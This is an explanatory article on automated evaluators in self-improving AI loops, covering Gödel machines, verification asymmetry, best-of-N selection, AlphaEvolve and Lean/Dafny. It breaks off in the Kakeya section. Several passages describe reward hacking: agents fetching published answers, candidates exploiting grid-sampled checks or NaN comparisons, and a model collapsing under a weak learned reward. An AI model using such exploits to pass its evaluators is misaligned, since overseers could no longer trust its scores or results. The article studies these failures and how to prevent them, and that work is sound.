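# The role of automated evaluators in self-improving AI systems

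## Automated evaluators and the generate-and-test loop

An automated evaluator is a program, a model or a measurement that scores the work of an AI system without a person judging each case. Examples include proof checkers, software test suites, language models that grade other models' answers, and counts of how often programmers keep the code that an assistant suggests. Automated evaluators matter most in systems that try many changes and keep the ones that score well, because these systems have only the score to distinguish improvements from mistakes.

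A self-improving AI system applies generate-and-test to itself. In 1966, the statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines, and in the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO had no dependable evaluator. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), its success depended heavily on a user who read the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. Language models now write candidate changes far faster than anyone could filter them, so this filtering must also be automated.

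### The parts of the loop

In a generate-and-test loop, a generator proposes candidates and an evaluator scores them. The generator is usually a language model instructed to modify an earlier candidate. A candidate may be a program, a new version of an agent, a change to a model or an answer. An archive stores candidates with their scores and ancestry, and supplies the starting points for new ones. Because a candidate is often code that nobody has read, the loop runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can read, change or contact. The system records telemetry from the run (output, running time, memory use, errors), which the evaluator uses to score the candidate.

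```
archive = {starting candidate, its score}
while budget remains:
    parent    = select(archive)
    candidate = generator(parent, task description)
    telemetry = run candidate in sandbox
    score     = evaluator(candidate, telemetry)
    if score is high enough: add candidate, score, parent to archive
```

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, closely follows the generate-and-test loop. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it samples programs from its database, puts them into prompts for a language model, compiles and scores the modified code the model returns, and stores only the best correct programs. Its ranking also gives some weight to variety, for instance in program length and complexity. In the mathematical work described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user still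 typically provides the evaluator.

Only the last line of the pseudocode keeps bad candidates out of the archive. If one gets in, `select` can pick it as a parent, and the generator then builds on it. A wrong score therefore does more harm in a loop than in a one-off exam.

### What a loop can change

Some loops change only an external program. A typical problem for AlphaEvolve is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. The loop improves the packing but does not change the language model that proposes it.

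Other loops change the agent. Ren and colleagues write an agent at time t as a pair, A(t) = (θ(t), Σ(t)). Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Σ for its scaffold, the code, prompts and tools around the model that turn it into an agent. They break the scaffold down further into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. One step of self-improvement is then

A(t+1) = U( A(1), …, A(t), E )

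where E is the signal that the agent produces by working on some set of tasks, such as a record of successes and failures, and U is the rule that turns the signal into a lasting change. The word "lasting" excludes a good deal. An agent that picks up a trick halfway through a conversation and loses it when the conversation ends has not improved itself in this sense.

Ren and colleagues observe that changes to the scaffold are comparatively quick and easy to undo, while changes to the weights are slow, expensive and global. A scaffold change is text that someone can read and revert, whereas training blends the scores of many thousands of attempts into the weights, along with any errors the evaluator made.

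The remaining target is the infrastructure that trains and runs models, which the formula does not include. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, lists data-center scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication kernels among AlphaEvolve's applications. A kernel is a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip. A faster kernel lowers the cost of the next training run without making any model more capable, but if that run produces the loop's next generator, the loop has indirectly improved itself. Kernel speed is easy to evaluate because the evaluator can time it directly, whereas it can judge a new scaffold only by how well the agent does on a sample of tasks.

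### Proof and test results as evidence

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, demanded a mathematical proof before a program may change itself. His Gödel machine, a theoretical design that takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the starting software itself and a utility function, which is typically the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

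u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

with s the state of the machine, Env the state of its environment, r(t) the reward at time t and T the end of the machine's life. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a proposed rewrite and a proof, until it finds a proof that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the software as it is. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, the proof searcher included.

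Checking a proof is trivial by design, because the searcher can alter it only through six instructions, none of which can insert an incorrect theorem. The comparison with leaving the software alone is demanding. An unchanged machine would keep searching, so the value of leaving it unchanged includes any better rewrite it might find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore more than an improvement on the current software. It is the best rewrite available, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

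The machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so, as Schmidhuber acknowledges, even a machine with unlimited computing power would miss some improvements. A machine with limited power also misses those whose proofs it cannot find in time. For current AI systems, this rules out nearly every improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coding agent that receives a new testing tool. The tool should help, but its effect depends on the model's training and the task, and it may just confuse the agent. Their system therefore tests the changed agent on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks.

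A Gödel machine with true axioms has no false positives (bad candidates that the evaluator accepts) and a vast number of false negatives (good candidates that it rejects). Accepting test results as evidence recovers many of the good candidates and lets in some bad ones. That seems clearly the right trade for anyone who wants a working system, but it means that the system's reliability depends on the quality of the tests instead of a proof. Even a proof only covers the utility function that somebody wrote down, so a provably optimal rewrite can still be unwelcome if that function leaves out something that matters.

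### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Generate-and-test is attractive because, for many problems, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. A sudoku with 30 printed digits has 51 blank cells, which can be filled in 9⁵¹ ways. A good solver rules out nearly all of these early, but it still has to search. Checking a finished grid takes only 27 short checks, one for each row, column and box, plus a check that the printed digits are unchanged.

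The gap between finding an answer and checking it is wider in factoring. Factoring RSA-250, a 250-digit number from a series of public challenges, took roughly 2,700 core-years of computing (one core-year is one processor core running for a year), according to the factoring team's announcement on the site of LORIA, a French computer-science laboratory. The announcement gives the two factors, which a laptop can multiply in an instant. RSA-250 held the record from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored RSA-260, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). RSA-260 has 862 bits, or 260 digits, as Cook notes in *New RSA number factored*. The ten extra digits made the factors harder to find, but checking them still takes one multiplication.

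Not every task is easier to check than to do. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei also observes that preparation can make checking easier. A competition mathematics problem becomes trivial to check with an answer key, and a programming exercise becomes quick to check with thorough tests. Somebody has to do this work beforehand, but the loop can then use the result thousands of times.

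Researchers disagree about whether software is easier to check than to write. Wei's example of an easy check is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which any layperson can quickly see is working. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), which draws on the team's experience of training Alibaba's coding models, argues that reliably checking an elaborate solution is now harder than generating one. The two positions probably concern different checks. A layperson can see that a page loads and a photograph appears, but not whether the site leaks passwords or would fail under a million users. If a loop searches hard for sites that look right to a layperson, there is no particular reason to expect those sites to be secure or to handle heavy traffic.

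Much research on self-improvement assumes that language models check answers better than they generate them. How much better a model is at checking its own output is an empirical question, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites findings that the assumption is fragile when the evaluator is imperfect. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats the gap between the two abilities as what drives self-improvement. In that model, a system that learns only from its own judgment improves more slowly as the gap narrows, and it can stop improving before the gap closes.

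### Why tests of intent are proxies

A sudoku grid that satisfies the rules is correct, because the rules fully define a solution. Most tasks people give to AI systems have no such rules. For example, someone may want a program that sorts customer records properly without having thought of everything "properly" includes. A test suite that checks the output on twenty sample files is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the person wants. A program that stored the twenty correct outputs and returned nonsense for any other file would pass it.

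Writing better tests helps but may never fully solve the problem. The Qwen Team argue that people often cannot state all their expectations until they see a counterexample, and that nobody can list the counterexamples in advance. Some of the tests the team examined were instead too strict, requiring the original programmer's spelling mistakes in the output, so a correct program would fail. Even in mathematics, where success sounds easy to define, the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

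The Qwen Team also appeal to Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behavior. This supports their argument less than it may appear to, because the theorem rules out only a method that works on all programs. People can still prove things about a particular program, or restrict the generator to programs that come with proofs. But someone still has to choose the statement to be proved, which raises the difficulty about intent again.

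Searching against a proxy makes the problem worse because the loop favors candidates that score well, even when they do so for bad reasons. Reward hacking means raising the evaluator's score without doing the intended task. The Qwen Team classes it as a special kind of false positive. An ordinary false positive passes because the tests happen to have a gap, whereas a reward-hacking agent actively exploits one, for instance by fetching the published solution from the internet.

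### False positives when improvements are rare

Even without any hacking, an accurate evaluator can fill an archive with mistakes. Suppose a loop produces 10,000 candidates, and 10 of them are real improvements. The evaluator accepts all 10, but it also wrongly accepts 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. About 110 candidates pass, and only about 9% of them are real improvements.

The general formula is

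share of real improvements among accepted candidates = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

where p is the proportion of candidates that are real improvements, a the proportion of real ones that the evaluator accepts, and f the proportion of the rest that it accepts. When the evaluator accepts every real improvement, f has to fall to about the size of p before even half of what passes is real. In the example that means an error rate of one in a thousand. And p may well shrink as the loop goes on and uses up the easy gains. With one real improvement in 10,000, the same evaluator would pass a batch that is about 1% real.

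A second test helps enormously if its errors are independent. Let it also accept every real improvement and 1% of the rest. Of the 100 bad candidates that survived the original test, about one survives both, so about 11 candidates remain and 10 of them, or 91%, are real. Running the original test again does nothing of the kind. If a bad candidate passed because the test never looks at empty files, it will pass on every repetition. (Repetition does help against random noise, such as a timing measurement that jumps around.)

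Even a modest failure of independence between the two tests removes most of the benefit of adding the second. If half of the bad candidates that passed the first test did so because of a flaw that both tests share, about 50 bad candidates also pass the second, and only about 17% of the accepted candidates are good, instead of 91%. Two test suites based on the same incomplete specification could easily overlap that much, as could two language models trained on similar text.

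The issue is most pressing for learned evaluators, which are trained or prompted models that score candidates. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks them below checks that execute the candidate, because their soundness must be tested empirically and is not guaranteed. It describes several repairs, including pooling the verdicts of many imperfect models, and treats them as a concession that any single learned check is open to attack. By the arithmetic above, the value of pooling depends much more on whether the models make different mistakes than on how many models there are.

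### Selecting the best of N candidates

Many evaluators return a number instead of a pass or a fail, and the loop keeps the candidate with the highest. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive what this selection achieves in a simple model. Each candidate has a true quality G and a proxy score P. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they are jointly normal, and their correlation is ρ. The loop draws N candidates independently and picks the one with the highest P. The expected true quality of the winner is then

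E[G of the winner] = ρ × E[ maximum of N standard normal draws ]

Under these assumptions, G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z, where Z is random noise independent of P. The loop selects on P alone, so the winner's Z still averages zero and its expected G is ρP.

For N = 4,096, the expected maximum is about 3.6 standard deviations. Selecting with a perfect evaluator (ρ = 1) gains all of that, and selecting with an evaluator with ρ = 0.5 gains about 1.8. In a simulation with 20,000 trials per setting, Reddy M and Karmakar found that the evaluator with ρ = 0.5 achieved 50.2% of the perfect evaluator's gain at N = 4,096, close to the 50% the formula predicts.

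The maximum grows very slowly with N, roughly as √(2 ln N), so adding candidates is a poor substitute for improving the evaluator. At ρ = 0.5, going from 4,096 candidates to 8,192 adds less than 0.1 to the true gain, while raising ρ to 0.6 adds about 0.36. For very large N, an evaluator with correlation ρ needs N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect evaluator that has N. At practical sizes, this approximation considerably overstates the number needed. To match a perfect evaluator that has 4 candidates, an evaluator with ρ = 0.5 needs about 30 by the exact formula, compared with 256 by the approximation.

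All this assumes that the noise Z is unrelated to the score, and exploitation breaks that assumption. Suppose one candidate in a thousand finds the answer file and copies it, which gives it a score 5 standard deviations above the mean but only average true quality. These cheats are so rare that they lower the correlation only from 0.50 to about 0.49. But a batch of 4,096 contains at least one of them 98% of the time, and the highest score then almost certainly belongs to a cheat. The formula predicts a gain of about 1.8, but the loop gets nearly nothing, because the correlation mostly reflects typical candidates and the loop selects extreme ones.

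Reddy M and Karmakar saw milder versions of this in experiments where a program searched for short programs, and running those programs gave the ground truth for checking the evaluator. A learned evaluator that looked only at surface features had a correlation of about 0.50 with the truth, yet at N = 4,096 its selections realized about 0.32 of the value of perfect selection. In a smaller space of programs, the true quality of its choices peaked near N = 512 and then fell, a pattern the formula can never produce. The formula can also be too pessimistic. A language model that judged Python code without running it had a correlation of only 0.12 with the test results but still realized 0.74 of the available value at N = 32, because it recognized the best candidates well even though it spaced out the others poorly.

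Training violates the model's assumptions more severely because the candidates no longer come from a fixed distribution. The generator changes in response to the score and produces more of whatever the evaluator overrates. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a small language model on Python problems for 400 steps, using a deliberately weak learned evaluator to supply the reward. The evaluator's score rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The true score, measured by running the tests, rose to 0.617 and then fell to 0.063 as the model settled on useless fragments of about 17 tokens. This was a single run, chosen to make the failure easy to see, so the size of the drop may not carry over to stronger evaluators. In a matching run, they refitted the same evaluator every 25 steps using real test results for a tenth of the attempts. The true score ended at 0.397, compared with 0.460 for a model trained on the real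 tests throughout.

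## AlphaEvolve: programs selected by hand-written scoring functions

AlphaEvolve scores every candidate program with a function that a person has written as ordinary code, and it mostly does without learned evaluators. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 and has applied it to open problems in mathematics and to the software and chips that Google uses to train and run its models.

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that searched for functions written in computer code, as Fawzi and Romera Paredes explain in *FunSearch* (2023). Language models sometimes confabulate, producing plausible but false statements. FunSearch addressed this by pairing the model with a systematic evaluator that gave low scores to programs based on bad ideas (*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, 2023). It found new solutions to the cap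 set problem, which asks how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
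| Model samples used | Millions | Thousands |
| Scores it can optimize | One | Several |

AlphaEvolve can use long evaluations only because it needs so few samples. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate a candidate. At that rate, 2,000 candidates take 200,000 compute-hours, and 2 million would take 200 million. Stronger language models probably explain much of the reduction in samples. AlphaEvolve improves as the underlying model improves, whereas FunSearch used small models and gained nothing from larger ones.

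### One pass through the loop

The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, and can add background material such as equations or research papers. Special comments in the program mark the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed. The starting program has to run, but it can be as simple as a function that always returns the same number. The evaluator is usually a Python function that returns one or more scores, where higher is better.

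For a mathematical problem, the evaluator can be very short. One example comes from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, in which Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In effect, it asks for a probability distribution on an interval of length 1/2 such that the sum of two independent draws has the lowest possible peak density. If the distribution consists of n steps of equal width, the task amounts to designing a loaded n-sided die. With pᵢ as the probability of side i, the quantity to minimize is

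peak = 2n × max over k of ( sum of pᵢpⱼ over all i + j = k )

or 2n times the probability of the most likely total of two rolls. A fair six-sided die rolls a total of 7 with probability 1/6, so its peak is 12 × 1/6 = 2. Before AlphaEvolve, the lowest peak that anyone had achieved was 1.50992, and mathematicians had proved that no distribution can get below 1.28. The evaluator needs only to check that the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, compute the peak, and return it with a minus sign.

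In each iteration, the language model's prompt contains a parent program and, as inspiration, a few others from the archive, all with their scores. The model responds with edits, each consisting of an exact passage from the parent and its replacement. It can also rewrite very short programs in full. Novikov and colleagues used two models together. The faster one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplied most of the ideas, and Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.

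AlphaEvolve then applies the edits and runs the new program. To save computing time, the user can order the tests by difficulty, so that a program reaches the harder ones only if it does well on the easier ones. The user can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to write into a function, such as the program's simplicity. This reintroduces a learned evaluator, though in a minor role, and Novikov and colleagues say they have not optimized AlphaEvolve for this kind of grading.

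The archive has to preserve variety as well as quality. If it kept only the top scorers, it would soon fill up with near-copies of one program, and the model's prompts would contain nothing else. AlphaEvolve's archive takes ideas from two older methods. MAP-Elites divides programs into cells by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell. A 40-line program that scores 0.80 can survive alongside a 400-line program that scores 0.85 because they are in different cells. Island models split the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs, so one early success cannot take over every group.

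### Search mode

For the die problem, asking the model to write down a good die would waste most of the computing power. Suppose a model call takes ten seconds and scoring a die takes a ten-thousandth of a second. A loop that gets one die from each call would spend nearly all its time waiting for the model.

In search mode, each candidate is instead a program that looks for good dice. The evaluator runs the program for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scores it by the best die it finds. At a ten-thousandth of a second per die, one model call leads to a million scored dice. This advantage disappears when scoring is slow. If each die took an hour to score, the program could not test even one in 100 seconds.

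AlphaEvolve gives each search program the best construction found so far to improve. Early in a run this favors programs that search broadly, and later it favors programs that make fine adjustments. The final winning program may therefore be useless on its own, because it can only refine what earlier programs built. Georgiev and colleagues accept this because the final construction is still a definite mathematical object that anyone can check. When they wanted a method that works at every size, they used a "generalizer mode", which scores a program on many sizes at once. In one case this led to a general construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which other AI tools then proved correct.

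AlphaEvolve's best-known result also came from evolving a search program. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Finding such a method is equivalent to writing a certain 16 × 16 × 16 array of numbers as a sum of simple arrays, one per multiplication. AlphaEvolve started from a standard numerical optimizer for this task and rewrote much of it over 15 successive changes. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and scored it on the fewest terms it reached and how often it reached that number.

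A numerical optimizer produces sums that are only approximately right, but a multiplication method must be exact, so the evaluator rounded every number to the nearest integer or half-integer. After rounding, a method is correct if 4,096 equalities hold exactly, one for each entry of the array. According to Novikov and colleagues, the result was the first method that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications and can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. This repeated use is what makes Strassen's approach valuable, and earlier methods with fewer than 49 multiplications do not allow it.

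### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on solved and open problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Most involve finding the largest or smallest possible value of some quantity. The team reported every problem it tried, even briefly, so the results are not limited to successes. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36, and fell short on the remaining 8.

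On the die problem, AlphaEvolve lowered the peak from 1.50992 to 1.5032. Beating the old record with a cheap language model cost a few dollars in model calls. AlphaEvolve also improved a record for kissing numbers, which count how many unit spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous best.

The kissing number result also shows a limitation of this kind of evaluator. It can confirm that a given arrangement works, but scoring one arrangement cannot prove that no better one exists. AlphaEvolve worked only on the lower bound. The best proved upper bound in 11 dimensions is 868, so the true number lies anywhere from 593 to 868.

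Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team, who were not experts in many of the fields, got comparable results in a day or two. Georgiev and colleagues similarly found AlphaEvolve excellent for problems where the right combination of standard ideas would be enough but nobody had spent the time to find it, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new insight.

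Some of the successes also depended on human help. One problem asks for a small set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record until the team showed it code for a known family of such sets. On another problem, in finite geometry, telling it that a better construction existed was enough for it to find constructions of about that quality. In the team's experience, AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. The 23 improvements therefore came from mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, which would presumably have made fewer on its own.

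### Smooth scores

An obvious scoring function for a kissing arrangement counts the spheres and rejects any arrangement in which two of them overlap. This is correct but gives the search little guidance, because it rejects 593 spheres with one tiny overlap just as it rejects 593 spheres in a heap, even though the first arrangement is almost valid.

Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres and scored the overlaps instead. Two outer spheres overlap when the distance d between their centers is less than 2, and each overlapping pair adds a penalty of 2 − d. The total over all 175,528 pairs falls gradually as the arrangement improves, and a total of zero means the arrangement is valid. On a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the team also got faster and better results from a distance-based score than it would expect from counting the touching pairs.

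With a smooth score, the search often stopped at a tiny positive total rather than zero, because computers store most numbers with limited precision. The team accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰, but a result counted only if a mathematical argument then showed that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one.

On some problems, AlphaEvolve's search drifted toward trivial solutions that were stable and scored well, so the team had to design an evaluator that did not reward them.

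### Leaky evaluators

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried asks for a function that makes a certain integral large. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals from the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. A theorem caps the true value at 0.411, so any higher score must be an error. On a problem without such a cap, a function that exploited the evaluator to beat the record by a small margin could easily pass for a discovery.

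Georgiev and colleagues call an evaluator "leaky" when, for example, it replaces a condition on infinitely many points with a test at finitely many. Suppose that a problem requires f(x) > 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and that the evaluator tests the 101 points 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1. The function

f(x) = cos(200πx)

passes. At the tested point x = k/100 its value is cos(2πk) = 1, but halfway to the next point it is cos(2πk + π) = −1. The function is negative on half of the interval, and the evaluator gives it full marks. A finer grid does not solve the problem, since cos(2000πx) passes a test at 1,001 evenly spaced points in the same way. Random points would catch both functions almost immediately. But a function that is negative on only a thousandth of the interval would still get past 100 random points about 90% of the time, and a loop that tries thousands of candidates has plenty of chances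 to find one.

A sound check needs a limit on how far f can fall between the tested points. Suppose that someone has proved that the slope of f is never steeper than L in either direction. With tested points a distance h apart, every x is within h/2 of one of them, so

f(x) ≥ (smallest tested value) − Lh/2

and f is positive everywhere if the smallest tested value is greater than Lh/2. For cos(200πx), L is 200π and h is 0.01, which makes Lh/2 equal to π, or about 3.14. The tested values are all 1, so the check now rejects the function.

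The sound check also rejects 2 + cos(200πx), which is positive everywhere, because every tested value is 3, which is less than Lh/2 (about 3.14). With ten times as many points, Lh/2 falls to about 0.31 and the smallest tested value is 1, so the function passes. On the same finer grid, cos(200πx) has a tested value of −1 and fails. The check may need more computation to recognize a good candidate, but it never accepts a bad one. The value of L must come from a proof, because estimating it from the original 101 tested values, which are all the same, would give a slope of zero.

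Restricting what the loop can propose is often easier. The die problem has no gaps of this kind because a step function cannot dip below zero in the middle of a step. The density of the sum is also linear between neighboring totals, so its peak must fall on one of the totals the evaluator computes. Georgiev and colleagues say they would use step functions if they tried their first problem again. The restriction could exclude the best possible function, but any record it produces is genuine.

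Candidates can also exploit flaws in the evaluator's code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluator, but it controls the evaluator's input, and some candidates got high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. A related mistake is easy to make with Python's special value "not a number", which represents the result of an undefined calculation. Any comparison of size with this value is false, so an evaluator that rejects a candidate if f(x) < 0 will let the value through, while one that accepts a candidate only if f(x) ≥ 0 will not. AlphaEvolve's interface now lets users test their evaluator in a sandbox before a long run, and a language model scans the setup for known kinds of reward hacking.

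### Uses at Google

AlphaEvolve becomes part of a self-improving system when Google uses its output to train or run the next models. Novikov and colleagues describe four such uses, and all the performance figures come from Google.

The simplest is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that runs out of memory while it still has processors free cannot take more jobs, so those processors sit idle. If c is the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job needs, and m the fraction of its free memory, AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine a priority of

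−( c + m + m/c + c/m )

and prefers the machine with the highest priority. Take a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and gets −3. A machine with 20 processors and 10 GB free has c = 0.1 and m = 0.8 and gets about −9. Choosing the second machine would leave it with 18 free processors and only 2 GB of memory, and the rule avoids that.

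The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Before deployment, engineers tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and after deployment they measured its effect across all of Google's machines. The measurements agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. A bad rule could have wasted capacity but could not have assigned a job to a machine unable to run it, because the rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found suitable.

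AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. It changed how the kernel divides a large multiplication into tiles, and the evaluator timed each version on real chips. The arithmetic stayed the same, which ruled out the cheating on correctness tests that the section on GPU kernels describes. Engineers collected matrix sizes from real use, gave half to the search and held out the rest for testing. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even a much larger speedup would not have changed the total by much. The saving in engineers' time is less certain, because Novikov and colleagues say the work would otherwise have taken several months, while Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement, says weeks.

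AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for the central calculation in most language models, by 32%. It edited the low-level code directly and could have broken it. The evaluator compared every version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, which, as the positivity example suggests, random inputs alone would not have established.

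AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's own AI chip. The chip's designers validated the change. However, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have been no worse without AlphaEvolve.

They call the gains from such self-improvement moderate and say each round of feedback takes months. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. It reported a 20% cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and a set of cache rules found in two days instead of months. It also reported customer results, such as doubling the training speed of one model at the payment company Klarna. The update does not describe the evaluators or held-out tests behind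 any of these numbers, so these results are weaker evidence than the scheduling and kernel results.

### How much the evolutionary search contributes

AlphaEvolve combines a strong language model, a carefully written evaluator and an evolving archive of earlier programs, so its results alone do not show how much the archive adds. Novikov and colleagues tested this by giving the model the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier candidates. This version did clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers with the same computing budget.

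*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same general type as AlphaEvolve that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. AlphaEvolve's particular details may therefore matter less than the general approach.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems, not including AlphaEvolve, on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run lasted 100 iterations. About 30% of the lines a typical run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, although changes to the program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score.

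To find out how much of the progress came from tuning alone, researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical runs, froze their structure and adjusted only their numbers. They used Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses earlier results to pick the next settings to try, with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the entire run. In one geometry problem, 100 iterations of evolution reached a score of 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of the run reached 0.886.

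This is good evidence that the later part of these runs was an inefficient way to adjust numbers. Evolution may still have been necessary, because the tuning started from programs that evolution had already produced. This evidence may also apply less to AlphaEvolve, which typically runs for thousands of samples. AlphaEvolve's evolved matrix-multiplication program also tested a range of its own settings whenever the evaluator ran it, so some of the tuning already happened within each evaluation.

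Pelleriti and colleagues also checked whether the gains in competitive programming were real by rescoring the best programs on private tests not used in the search. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their public scores rose without a matching private gain. On one problem, one system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

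## Lean and Dafny: proof checkers as evaluators

A loop can overfit to a set of tests because the tests cover only some inputs. A proof can cover all of them, and a proof checker verifies it mechanically, accepting it only if every step follows from a fixed set of rules. A proof that passes is equally sound whether an expert wrote it or a language model found it after a thousand wrong attempts.

### How Lean and Dafny differ

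Lean checks mathematical proofs. Users write definitions, theorems and proofs in its programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. Suppose Lean already has proofs that 6 is even and that the square of any even number is even. To prove that 6² is even, a user applies the general theorem to 6. The kernel confirms that there is a proof that 6 is even, as the theorem requires, and that the conclusion matches the user's statement. Most proofs have far more steps, and users rely on commands that search for those steps automatically. A bug in one of these commands does little harm, because the kernel still checks the proofs the command produces.

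Dafny checks that code meets a specification, which the programmer writes next to the code. It translates the two into logical statements, called proof obligations, that must all hold for the code to be correct. An automatic solver then tries to prove each one. This spares the programmer most of the proof, but a bug in the translation or the solver could make Dafny accept an incorrect program, so Dafny's users have to trust much more software than Lean's small kernel.

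The solver can also fail to prove things that are true. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds the first place where a value x occurs in an array. It looks at each element in turn and stops when it reaches x. The code is correct, but Dafny can't prove it unless the programmer adds loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through the loop, such as "none of the elements passed so far equals x". Without them, Dafny rejects the program, which is a false negative.

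### A proved program that does not sort

A specification can leave out something that everyone takes for granted. The following Dafny program should sort a list `a` into a list `b`:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires that no element of `b` be larger than any later element. The program returns an empty list, in which nothing is out of order, so Dafny accepts it.

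Requiring `b` to be as long as `a` would rule out the empty list but not a list of zeros. If every element of `b` also had to come from `a`, the program could still turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 1]. The missing condition is

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

which says that each value occurs equally often in both lists. With both conditions, only the correctly sorted list passes. The program could still be uselessly slow, for instance by trying every ordering of the list until it reached a sorted one. A list of 20 different items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

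Dafny makes no mistake in any of these cases. The specification is still a proxy for what the programmer wants, but it is only a few lines long, and a person can read it.

### The Kakeya pipeline

In pure mathematics, people usually know which statement they want to prove, and the harder step is writing a proof that Lean can check. Google DeepMind automated this step for part of the finite field Kakeya problem. The problem concerns a d-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is prime. A line that leaves one side of the grid re-enters on the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to find one with as few points as possible.

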